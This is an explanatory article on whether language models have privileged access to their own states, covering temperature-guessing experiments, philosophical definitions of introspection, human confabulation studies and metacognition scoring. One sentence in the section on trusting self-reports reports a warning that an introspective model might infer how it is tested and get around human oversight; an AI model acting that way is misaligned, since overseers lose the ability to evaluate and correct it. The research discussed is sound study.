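# Measuring Privileged Self-Access in Language Models with Metacognition Methods

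## What is privileged self-access?

Privileged self-access is a way of learning about oneself that is more reliable than any method available to an outsider with the same information. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. A person with an itch normally knows about it without checking for a rash, whereas a friend has to notice the scratching or ask. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have privileged self-access. These programs have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and they write by making such predictions repeatedly.

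Language models often produce self-reports, which are statements about themselves, such as that they are sure of an answer or that they rejected an option for a certain reason. It is sometimes easy to check whether a self-report is true, but it is harder to establish what information it was based on, because a second program reading the same conversation might have produced the same statement about the first and been right just as often.

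### Guessing the temperature

A setting called sampling temperature makes the problem concrete. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each new token the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random in line with them. The temperature, T, controls how much the differences between scores matter. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, gives the usual formula for the probability of a token with score $u_i$:

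$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_l \exp(u_l/T)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 88%. This rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 73% at a temperature of 2. Low temperatures therefore make text more predictable, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and high temperatures make unlikely words appear more often.

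Can a model tell which setting it is running at? Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tried this on Gemini Pro 1.0, an older Google model. They asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, to reflect on whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and to finish with one word, HIGH or LOW. With the temperature at 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and finished with LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and finished with HIGH. Both verdicts were right, although nobody had trained the model for the task and its training data could not have contained the setting of a new conversation. (Comșa and Shanahan offered these runs as illustrations and noted that others went wrong.)

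Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, suspected that the model was only judging how odd its sentence sounded. In their first study, they gave a varied version of the request to four newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and specified that it be factual, crazy or, in the neutral version, neither. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures between 0 and 2, for a total of 567 runs per model.

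Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, and three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the invented creatures than for elephants. If the models could detect their own temperature to some degree, their verdicts should have varied with the temperature setting rather than the adjective.

For the second study Song and colleagues brought in outsiders. They took the sentences from runs at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above, and compared accuracy in three conditions:

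- Self-reflection: the model writes the sentence and judges its own temperature in the same response.
- Within-model prediction: a fresh run of the same model receives the sentence, with a description of the prompt, and judges the temperature of whatever model wrote it.
- Across-model prediction: a different model gets the same material and the same task.

A model with inside information about itself should be most accurate in self-reflection. But self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and neither beat random guessing.

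The comparison was slightly unfair to self-reflection. In self-reflection, the model gave its verdict in the same response as the sentence, so a high temperature also made the verdict noisier, while all the predictors ran at temperature 0. Within-model prediction removes this disadvantage, but doing so did not help.

A larger reservation is that temperature doesn't directly affect a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer between input and output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe how each layer reads a running list and adds its own results to it. Temperature comes in only after the last layer, when scores turn into probabilities. Given the same text so far, the hidden states are identical at T = 0.5 and T = 1.5, so a model can infer its temperature only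 from tokens already drawn. The null result therefore counts against the claim that models have privileged access to their temperature, but it is much weaker evidence about facts that are represented inside the network, as a model's confidence in an answer might be.

### Three definitions and a thermometer

Comșa and Shanahan nevertheless count the temperature reports as introspection. Under their "lightweight" definition, a model introspects when it correctly describes one of its own internal states or mechanisms, and that state or mechanism helped cause the description. In the elephant case, the temperature setting shapes the sentence, and the model reaches its verdict by reasoning about that sentence.

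The lightweight definition does exclude some self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a poem about elephants and explain how it had written the poem. Its explanation included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. The researchers attributed this to imitation of human writers. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account of oneself based on what is generally plausible. The lightweight definition also requires accuracy. The four models in the later experiment gave verdicts at chance level, so it is doubtful that they reliably met even this standard.

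In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. M2 may use the data in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In their examples, knowing that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 is not introspection, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails as well, even when true, because the developer is likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might be introspective if M1's training included no corrections of its multiplication. If it included many, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them.

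Song and colleagues propose a more demanding definition: a system introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfectly reliable. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation, which presumably excludes people such as an experimenter who set the temperature and so already knows it. Running the same calculation on worse hardware does not count as using more computation.

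Their argument against the lightweight definition uses a thought experiment. An experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, wakes her, shows her the thermometer and asks whether she has a fever. She reads it and answers correctly. Hardly anyone would call this introspection, but it meets the lightweight standard because her answer is accurate and a causal chain runs from her body through the thermometer to her report.

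Binder's definition leaves it unclear whether the patient introspects, because the answer depends on whether the thermometer reading counts as part of the question. A second person given the reading along with the question will answer as well as she does, so she has not introspected, but a second person given only the question has to guess, so she counts as having introspected. The elephant sentence raises the same difficulty, because the model produced that evidence itself after receiving the question. Binder and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their experiments by making the model answer without writing out any reasoning first.

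On Song's definition, a patient who reads her temperature off a thermometer has not introspected, because anyone in the room can read it as well as she can with the same effort. Suppose instead that she wakes and says she feels feverish before anybody has fetched a thermometer. A bystander glancing at her would probably judge less accurately. With a thermometer, he might do better than she does, but this doesn't count against her under the definition because fetching one takes him extra effort.

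In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey finds Song's definition the more compelling of the two. Lindsey would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. Binder and colleagues tested a model's knowledge of how it would respond to a prompt, which Lindsey would call self-modeling or self-knowledge.

### Privileged and peculiar access

In *Introspection and Evidence*, the philosopher Alex Byrne distinguishes privileged access from peculiar access. A person has privileged access to her own mental states if her beliefs about them are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. She has peculiar access if she can learn about them in a way that works only in her own case. For example, whatever method Byrne uses to detect his own itch can't detect anyone else's.

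Privileged access in this sense is comparative, so it can be quite poor. Byrne gives the example of a novice astronomer who is bad at knowing whether he sees a planet, because he may mistake the pole star for Venus. He is probably even worse at knowing whether the colleague next to him sees one, since her eyes may be closed or her telescope may point elsewhere.

In his half of the exchange in Byrne and Boyle (2011), *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne adds that neither peculiar nor privileged access entails the other, though peculiar access presumably explains why people have privileged access. A method that only one person can use to learn about her own mind can still be unreliable, which would give her peculiar access without privileged access. Conversely, someone who learns about herself only by watching her own behavior, just as she learns about her neighbors, has no peculiar access,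 but she may know herself better than they know her because she has been watching for longer. Byrne's broad usage allows this to count as introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rules it out, on the ground that a process is not introspective if it yields knowledge of one's own mind and of other minds in a similar manner.

The definition of privileged self-access at the start of this section includes the words "with the same information" because of cases like the woman who has watched herself for longer. A model may have seen a lot of its own output during training. If it then judges itself more accurately than an outside observer does, that extra exposure could fully explain the advantage.

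The temperature case involves neither kind of access, because anyone can read any sentence and judge how strange it is. The thermometer case fails for the same reason. Byrne would also exclude it because he limits introspection to unaided means. By his definition, learning of one's own anger from a "cerebroscope", an imaginary instrument that reads the brain, is not introspection.

Experiments can measure reliability directly. Byrne compares one person's beliefs about herself with her beliefs about others. Most tests on language models hold the target fixed and change the judge, which has the advantage that an easy or difficult target affects both sides alike. The quantity of interest is then the self-advantage:

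$$\text{self-advantage} = \text{accuracy of the self-report} - \text{accuracy of the outside observer}$$

Both accuracies must be computed on the same items, by checking the reports against the same independently measured facts (the ground truth). For temperature, the ground truth is the number the experimenter set. A positive self-advantage is evidence of privileged access, but we can infer little from it about how the model arrives at its reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense also requires second-order computation, which is processing that represents something about the model's own states and not only about the task.

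### What the outside observer may see

Song's definition refers to any process available to a third party, and no experiment can test them all. Researchers instead pick an observer, so a self-advantage shows only that the model did better than that observer. The result depends heavily on what information the observer was given.

The most restricted observer sees only the prompt. Singh and colleagues train simple classifiers on the input alone and compare them with the model's statements about its own hidden states. If a classifier does as well as the model, the model's success is not evidence that it used any internal information. In the temperature case, such an observer could predict most of the verdicts because the prompt contained the word "crazy", but it would have no information about the true setting.

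An observer with the prompt and the output is the usual choice. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, build it into their definition: a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, while the model can because its internal states encode it. (They describe the outsider in the temperature experiment as able to infer the setting, which is more than the reported accuracies support.)

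Observers can also learn from a model's past behavior. Binder and colleagues fine-tune M2 on a record of M1's behavior before the test. But M2 may still predict M1 less accurately than M1 predicts itself, just because M2 is a different sort of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model resembles itself more than any other model, so its answers will tend to fit its own behavior best even without introspection. They therefore compare it with very similar models, such as one of the same design trained from a different random starting point, and look for an advantage beyond what similarity predicts.

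Mikhaylovskiy estimates temperature from token probabilities by finding the value of T that makes the tokens in a text most probable, given the model's scores. On 200-token texts, the estimates for most models were close to the true setting, with systematic errors at the low and high ends. The estimator did not have to be the model that wrote the text. Models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably well, although for some other pairs the estimates bore almost no relation to the true values. An outside observer with a related model can therefore often recover a number that GPT-4.1 could not report about itself, but the two experiments are not strictly comparable because a 200-token text provides much more evidence than one sentence about elephants.

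The best-equipped observer reads the model's hidden states, usually with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from these lists of numbers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares a probe trained on a model's own hidden states with one trained on a different model's, to see which better predicts whether the first model's answers are correct.

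An outsider who has all of a model's hidden states, or can run an exact copy, has all the information the model has. Aoki's definition avoids this problem by limiting the observer to text. Song's definition lets the observer look inside the model but takes into account how much computation that requires. A model could therefore have privileged access in Aoki's sense but not in Song's, if a probe that used little computation read the same fact more accurately than the model reported it. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* also accounts for resources, giving a second model, M2, the same resources for training and answering as the first model, M1, along with M1's inputs and outputs. If M1 can describe itself only by simulating itself and observing the result, M2 can run the same simulation and do equally well.

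Researchers can also create a fact that exists only inside the network. In concept injection, they add a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept to a model's hidden states while it runs, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Someone reading the prompt can't see the injection, but the output may reveal the concept, so Lindsey credited a model with introspective awareness only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept.

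### Trusting what models say about themselves

Li gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. The easiest way for the user to find out what drove the diagnosis is to ask the model. Suppose the model went along with the user's guess, against the clinical evidence. An explanation based on what usually supports such a diagnosis will mention symptoms and sound right to a doctor. Only an explanation that depends on what happened inside the model has much chance of mentioning the guess if an outside reader would not have suspected it.

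If a model has no self-advantage, its self-reports can still be useful, but Song and colleagues note that relying on them is no different in practice from using an external evaluator. Privileged access would let people learn things from a model that are difficult or impossible to find out otherwise. However, Binder and colleagues warn that a model able to introspect might work out how it is being tested and use that to get around human oversight. Reviewing the evidence in November 2026, Barez and colleagues judged privileged access possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

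Binder and colleagues also hope that people could someday ask a model whether it is suffering or has unmet desires. They write that people currently presume the answers are artifacts of training. These questions have no agreed ground truth to score a report against, so any reason to believe the answers would have to come from the model's accuracy on facts that can be checked.

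## Do people explain their own choices better than strangers can?

People usually have an answer when asked why they took a job or liked a film. Psychologists can check such answers by changing a single feature of the situation for half of the participants. If the choices shift, that feature influenced them, whatever the participants say about it.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments of this kind, added several new ones, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In this account, someone explaining a choice judges how plausible it is that a factor of that kind would lead to such a choice, rather than recalling the actual cause. She relies on what Nisbett and Wilson call a priori causal theories, many of which come from her culture. A stranger from the same culture shares those theories,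 so he should guess about as well as she does.

### Stockings and detergent

In the best-known of these studies, interviewers in shops posed as consumer surveyors and asked 378 passersby which of four nightgowns was the best quality. They asked 52 others the same question about four pairs of nylon stockings. The researchers had been trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of the garments, but they noticed that people favored whichever item was farthest to the right. Shoppers picked the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, although all four pairs were identical. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

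The pairs of stockings were identical, so any explanation that one pair had better fabric was false. But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The study is evidence that people can miss a cause of their own choices, but Nisbett and Wilson report no strangers' guesses to compare with the shoppers' explanations.

A study of word associations did include strangers. In the first part, 81 male students memorized a list of word pairs, eight of which served as hidden cues. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when he later had to name a detergent. The cues doubled the average frequency of the target words, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide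 was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

When the researchers asked specifically about the cues, roughly a third of the students agreed that the cues had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson then tested whether these reports reflected real awareness. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the cue had influenced. If people can tell when a cue has worked on them, this ratio should be close to 100%. Across the eight words, it ranged from 0 to 244%.

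The strangers heard a description of the study and estimated how likely each cue was to affect its target. Their estimates correlated positively with the students' reports, but both the estimates and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects.

However, the experiment measures the cue's effect on the group and can't identify which students it affected, so individual explanations are hard to score. Out of 100 students who saw a cue, about 20 gave the target word, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. A student who said he chose the word because of his mother's shopping could be one of these 10, in which case he may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

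They found the same agreement between participants and outsiders when the supposed cause had no effect at all. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage on the messiness of the baby's crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect. (A companion report by Wilson et al. covers four experiments with this general design, in which people likewise denied real influences and reported absent ones.)

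Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, but their own predictions about which stimuli would have an effect were no more accurate overall than the participants' reports. Most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many of those they expected to have no effect had one.

### The job candidate

Nisbett and Bellows (1977) designed an experiment to compare participants with strangers on the same items, including some on which both groups ought to do well. Nisbett and Wilson describe it in detail. Women read what they believed was the file of a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center, with a letter of recommendation and a long report of her interview. The researchers varied five factors independently:

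- The file made clear that the applicant was physically attractive, or did not mention her looks.
- It described superb academic credentials, or did not mention any.
- It reported that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or it left this out.
- It reported that she had been in a serious car accident, or it left this out.
- The reader expected to meet this applicant, or a different one.

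Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. She then rated, on a seven-point scale, how the factors had influenced each judgment. The strangers, who never saw a file, used the same scale to answer general questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence how much they liked her. The researchers measured each factor's actual effect by comparing the average ratings from participants whose file included it with those from participants whose file did not.

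Every judgment thus has a set of real effects, a set of average self-reports and a set of average guesses, with one number per factor in each. These are the correlations between them:

| Judgment | Self-reports with strangers' guesses | Self-reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |

For the intelligence judgment, the strangers' guesses correlated at .98 with the real effects. On the other three judgments, the strangers did about as badly as the participants.

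The theory predicted this. Everybody knows that good grades are supposed to be a sign of intelligence, but far fewer know of the earlier finding that people tend to rate someone more favorably if they expect to meet her.

Equal accuracy alone wouldn't show that participants and strangers used the same method. Suppose one person guesses ages from faces and another from voices. Both could be off by five years on average, yet they would often be wrong about different people. In this experiment, the two groups agreed closely with each other even on the three judgments where neither agreed with the facts. That is hard to explain unless they drew on a common source, and shared causal theories are the obvious candidate.

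Researchers had usually counted a correct report as proof of awareness. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter criterion, that the report must be more accurate than one from observers who have only a general description of the stimulus and the response. The self-advantage, which is participants' accuracy minus observers' accuracy, must therefore be positive. For intelligence it was .94 − .98, or −.04, so the participants' reports, though very accurate, are no evidence that they observed their own thinking.

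This tie at high accuracy is more informative than the three near zero. The high correlations show that participants understood the question and that the researchers had measured the effects well enough to recognize a good answer. Since the strangers did equally well from general knowledge, inner access isn't needed to explain the participants' accuracy. Where self-reports are unrelated to the facts, there is no accuracy to explain, so the strangers' scores add little. The low correlations could also come from noisy measurements or from factors that had hardly any effect. However, the strangers' score of .98 on intelligence left almost no room for anyone to do better, so participants might have had some access that the test couldn't reveal.

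The correlations are also very imprecise because each is based on only five factors. With five points, a correlation must be above about .88 or below about −.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If we treat the factors as a random sample of possible influences, the 95% confidence interval around the .14 for sympathy runs from about −.85 to .91. This range is wide enough that participants may still have known something about their own judgments.

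Smith and Miller (1978) objected to the statistics too. They reanalyzed the data from this experiment and reported clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They also said the theory never defines the "processes" that people supposedly can't report, and urged researchers to study when people have access rather than whether they do. Peter White went further and called his 1980 reply a "refutation" in its title.

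*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement between participants and observers is a confounded test of access, and that the data don't hold up once demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects, are analysed. For example, asking people whether a noise affected their opinion of a film suggests that it might have. A stranger who hears about the experiment can pick up the same suggestion, so the two may agree because they made the same guess about what the researcher expects. Nisbett and Wilson concede that this may have contributed to some results, including one in which 55% of students said that a power saw in the hall had lowered their ratings of a film when it had no detectable effect. Demand characteristics are a less convincing explanation of the shoppers' answers, because the shoppers denied that position had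 affected their choice even after the interviewer suggested it.

### Swapped photographs

All these experiments detect false reports by comparing groups. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch one person giving a false reason on one occasion. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. But for three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

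After excluding two people who saw through a badly performed trick, the researchers had 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed the swap immediately on 46 of them, or 13%. Including swaps that people identified only after learning about the trick, even if they also picked out some genuine photographs, brought the total to at most 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, rather than two or five seconds, but even then they immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces.

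Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with the participants afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real, which suggests they hadn't simply noticed the swaps and kept quiet out of politeness. In the interviews, the researchers also described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to anyone who hadn't voiced suspicion. Of the people who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed.

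The researchers called the effect choice blindness. They then asked raters to compare the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices, without telling them which were which. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The two sets of reasons were also similar in length, verb tense, amount of laughter and number of empty answers. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those reports.

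Some people undeniably confabulated, such as those who chose the blonde and then praised the dark hair of the woman in the photograph. Other reports must have been based on the original choice, because they mentioned a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Many answers would have fitted either face.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which people often cited but no research program had carried on. It does fix the problem with the detergent study, because the experimenter knows exactly which face each person chose. However, he doesn't know why they chose it. This matters for what Johansson and colleagues call a "radical reading" of their results, on which confabulation is the norm and even the reasons for real choices are suspect.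 The raters compared features like confidence and detail, and a true account needn't differ from a false one in any of them. Nobody could check whether the reasons for the real choices were true. Nor did any strangers guess at the reasons, so the experiment can't yield a self-advantage. (Researchers have since tried similar swaps on language models.)

Participants may also have mostly forgotten the face, in which case the results would reflect memory for choices more than access to reasons. Johansson and colleagues mention this explanation but find it hard to reconcile with theories in which intentions guide action. They have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them.

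Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that help with introspection also makes people much better at noticing swaps. They repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided the participant through carefully describing how she had made the choice. With this guidance, participants detected 80% of the swaps. This still doesn't show that they knew their reasons better than a stranger would, since remembering the choice in detail is enough to notice a swap.

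### Homes and movies

The best evidence that people can explain their own choices better than strangers can comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices between two hypothetical homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, participants chose between real movies, which differed in attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The instructions told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

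To get a ground truth, the researchers worked backwards from the choices. In the standard model of such decisions, a person gives each attribute $i$ a weight $w_i$ and adds up the weighted attributes of an option. If $x_{A,i}$ is how home A scores on attribute $i$, its overall value and the probability of choosing it over home B are

$$V_A = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, x_{A,i} \qquad\qquad P(A) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_A)}{\exp(\beta V_A)+\exp(\beta V_B)}$$

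The second formula is the same one that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, except that $\beta$ replaces $1/T$. A high $\beta$ means the person nearly always takes the option she values more. Given 100 choices, a computer can estimate the weights that best explain them.

People often take shortcuts instead. They may go by a single attribute, weight all the attributes they care about equally, or consider which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted six models that covered the standard method and the possible combinations of these shortcuts. The standard model fit best for only 40% of participants. Earlier researchers, including Gavanski and Hoffman, who compared people with observers in 1987, had assumed that everyone used the standard method. This assumption can make an accurate report look wrong, because the researcher checks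 it against weights that the person never used.

Participants knew their weights well. The correlation between each person's nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, so they could get a nearly perfect correlation by naming it. Without them, the averages for homes were still .75 and .82.

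The researchers then recruited strangers, paired each one with an earlier participant and showed them all 100 of that person's choices. To make sure they followed along, the strangers had to click the option the person had chosen. They also earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not. The strangers' average correlations were about .63 for homes and .32 for movies, giving a self-advantage of .17 and .25. Participants were also better than strangers at identifying which shortcuts they had used, but fewer than half got the full combination right (35% for homes in the first study and 47% for movies, where guessing would give about 17%).

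Experts hadn't expected people to know their weights this well. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of .44 on average. The highest prediction was .80, which only three made. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of .32.

These results do not entirely refute Nisbett and Wilson, who had allowed that a person can be more accurate than an observer without any access to her mental processes. She may remember how she reacted to similar things before, and she knows what she was paying attention to and what she intended. Someone who decides to ignore everything except traffic and then reports having done so is reporting an intention, and on their theory she should be more accurate than a stranger. The new results are a bigger problem for the popular version of the theory, on which people generally lack insight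 into their own choices.

Morris and colleagues tried to rule out some kinds of private knowledge. People with more experience of choosing homes or movies didn't report their weights more accurately, as they should have if participants had relied on memories of past decisions. Strangers of a similar age and background didn't make better guesses, as they should have if participants had relied on beliefs typical of people like them. These tests are rather indirect, since two people of the same age and background can want very different things in a home. The researchers say they haven't definitively excluded such explanations.

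Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, which they called a causal theory control. Their example was stockbrokers, who can say roughly how much weight they give to a company's growth or earnings but may only be repeating what they learned in training. To find out, a researcher can ask a broker for his weights before he evaluates any stocks, or ask him what weights a colleague would use. If these answers predict the broker's real weights as well as his later self-report does, there is no reason to think he learned anything by observing his own judgments. Morris and colleagues asked for weights only after the choices, so part of the self-advantage may come from preferences that people could have stated in advance.

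The participants' advantage also depends on who the stranger is. The ground truth in these studies is inferred from the 100 choices, so a statistical program that made the same inference would match it perfectly, and the participants couldn't beat it. The human strangers they did beat had to keep track of nine attributes over 100 choices and estimate the weights in their heads.

Even so, the comparison with the job-candidate experiment suggests when people are likely to have an advantage. Readers of the applicant's file had little advantage, because any stranger could predict that her credentials would influence judgments of her intelligence, and few readers would suspect that the prospect of meeting her influenced their own judgments. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so she couldn't compare her reactions with and without the spilled coffee. The people choosing homes, by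 contrast, saw every attribute labeled in a table, weighed the attributes repeatedly, and differed in what they wanted. If everyone cared about the same attributes, a stranger could do well by reporting his own preferences, but this works less well the more people vary.

Withholding relevant evidence from strangers also gives participants an advantage. In the job-candidate experiment, strangers did as well as participants despite this disadvantage, since they never saw the file. A lack of behavioral evidence can't explain why strangers did worse than participants in the newer studies, because there they saw every choice.

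A stronger test would use a cause that is both hidden from strangers and specific to the person. Morris and colleagues suggest influencing people's weights with subtle visual cues, whose effects would be hard to predict, and checking whether people can report how their choices changed. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by training it to have particular weights.

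## How is a person's knowledge of their own accuracy scored?

It is easier to check whether a person knows that her answer is right than whether she knows why she chose it. A quiz question has a correct answer, so an experimenter can mark each response and compare the mark with how sure the person said she was. Psychologists use these confidence ratings to study metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking. They call answering the question the type 1 task and rating confidence in the answer the type 2 task.

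### Calibration, sensitivity and bias

Saying that someone "knows what she knows" can mean several things. She may be well calibrated, so that when she says she is 80% sure of an answer, she is right about 80% of the time. She may have high type 2 sensitivity, meaning her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Or her confidence may be at a sensible level overall. Psychologists call a general tendency to give high or low ratings confidence bias.

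These properties can come apart. Suppose four people each answer 60% of the questions correctly:

| | Confidence ratings | Average rating | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% on every answer | 60% | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| Bea | 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 86% | No | Perfectly | 0.26 |
| Cleo | 95% on every answer | 95% | No | No | 0.36 |
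| Dee | 90% on a random half, 30% on the rest | 60% | No | No | 0.33 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for finding her mistakes. Bea's ratings identify every mistake, although she is badly overconfident. Her example comes from *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014). Cleo is strongly biased, and her ratings are neither well calibrated nor useful for finding her mistakes. Dee has no overall bias, since her average rating matches her accuracy, but both of the ratings she uses are far off. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme version of Bea, someone who rates every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 99%.

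The Brier score in the last column is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Ana therefore beats Bea, even though only Bea's ratings reveal which answers to throw out. Fleming and Lau give a standard way to split the score into parts. If a person gives $N_j$ of her $N$ answers the rating $f_j$, a share $\bar{c}_j$ of those are right, and her overall accuracy is $\bar{c}$, then

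$$\text{Brier} = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j - \bar{c}_j)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (\bar{c}_j - \bar{c})^2$$

The first term depends only on accuracy and is 0.24 for everyone in the table. The middle term is the calibration error, which is 0 for Ana and 0.26 for Bea. The last term, called resolution, improves the score when ratings sort answers into groups with different accuracies. It is 0 for Ana and 0.24 for Bea, so Bea's excellent resolution almost offsets her poor calibration.

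Calibration only makes sense when ratings are probabilities. A 4 on a four-point scale doesn't stand for a particular chance of being right, but researchers can still test whether a person gives 4s more often to her right answers than to her wrong ones. This is usually more interesting than calibration for studying what people know about their own accuracy, because Ana could get her perfect calibration by learning her average score and giving it as her confidence in every answer.

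### Separating skill from bias in the answers

The usual way of scoring type 2 sensitivity builds on signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the type 1 task. Suppose a person sees one of two patterns, A or B, on each trial and says which it was. The theory assumes that each pattern produces an amount of internal evidence that varies across trials in a bell curve, and that B produces more evidence on average than A. The person answers "B" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

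Her skill is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. This distance is called d' ("d-prime"). Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two proportions are enough to estimate d'. The hit rate is the share of B trials on which she answers "B", and the false alarm rate is the share of A trials on which she answers "B". Then

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

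where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

If she is right on 84% of trials with either pattern, her hit rate is 0.84 and her false alarm rate is 0.16. Her d' is therefore about 1 − (−1), or 2. If she then becomes reluctant to answer "B" and moves her criterion one standard deviation to the right, her hit rate falls to 0.50 and her false alarm rate to 0.02, so she is right on only 74% of trials. But her d' is still 2, because she can tell the patterns apart as well as before.

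### Scoring the confidence ratings

The type 2 task has hits and false alarms of its own. Suppose the same person, with her original criterion, gives 1,000 answers and rates her confidence in each as high or low:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 840 right answers | 672 | 168 |
| 160 wrong answers | 96 | 64 |

The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers rated high-confidence, here 80%. The type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers rated high-confidence, here 60%. Her ratings are somewhat informative, since 88% of her high-confidence answers are right, compared with 72% of her other answers.

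AUROC2 turns these rates into a single score. It is the area under a curve that plots the type 2 hit rate against the type 2 false alarm rate. A finer rating scale gives several points on the curve, because each rating can serve in turn as the boundary between low and high confidence. With only two ratings there is one point, at (0.6, 0.8), and straight lines join it to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under them is

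$$\text{AUROC2} = \frac{1 + 0.80 - 0.60}{2} = 0.60$$

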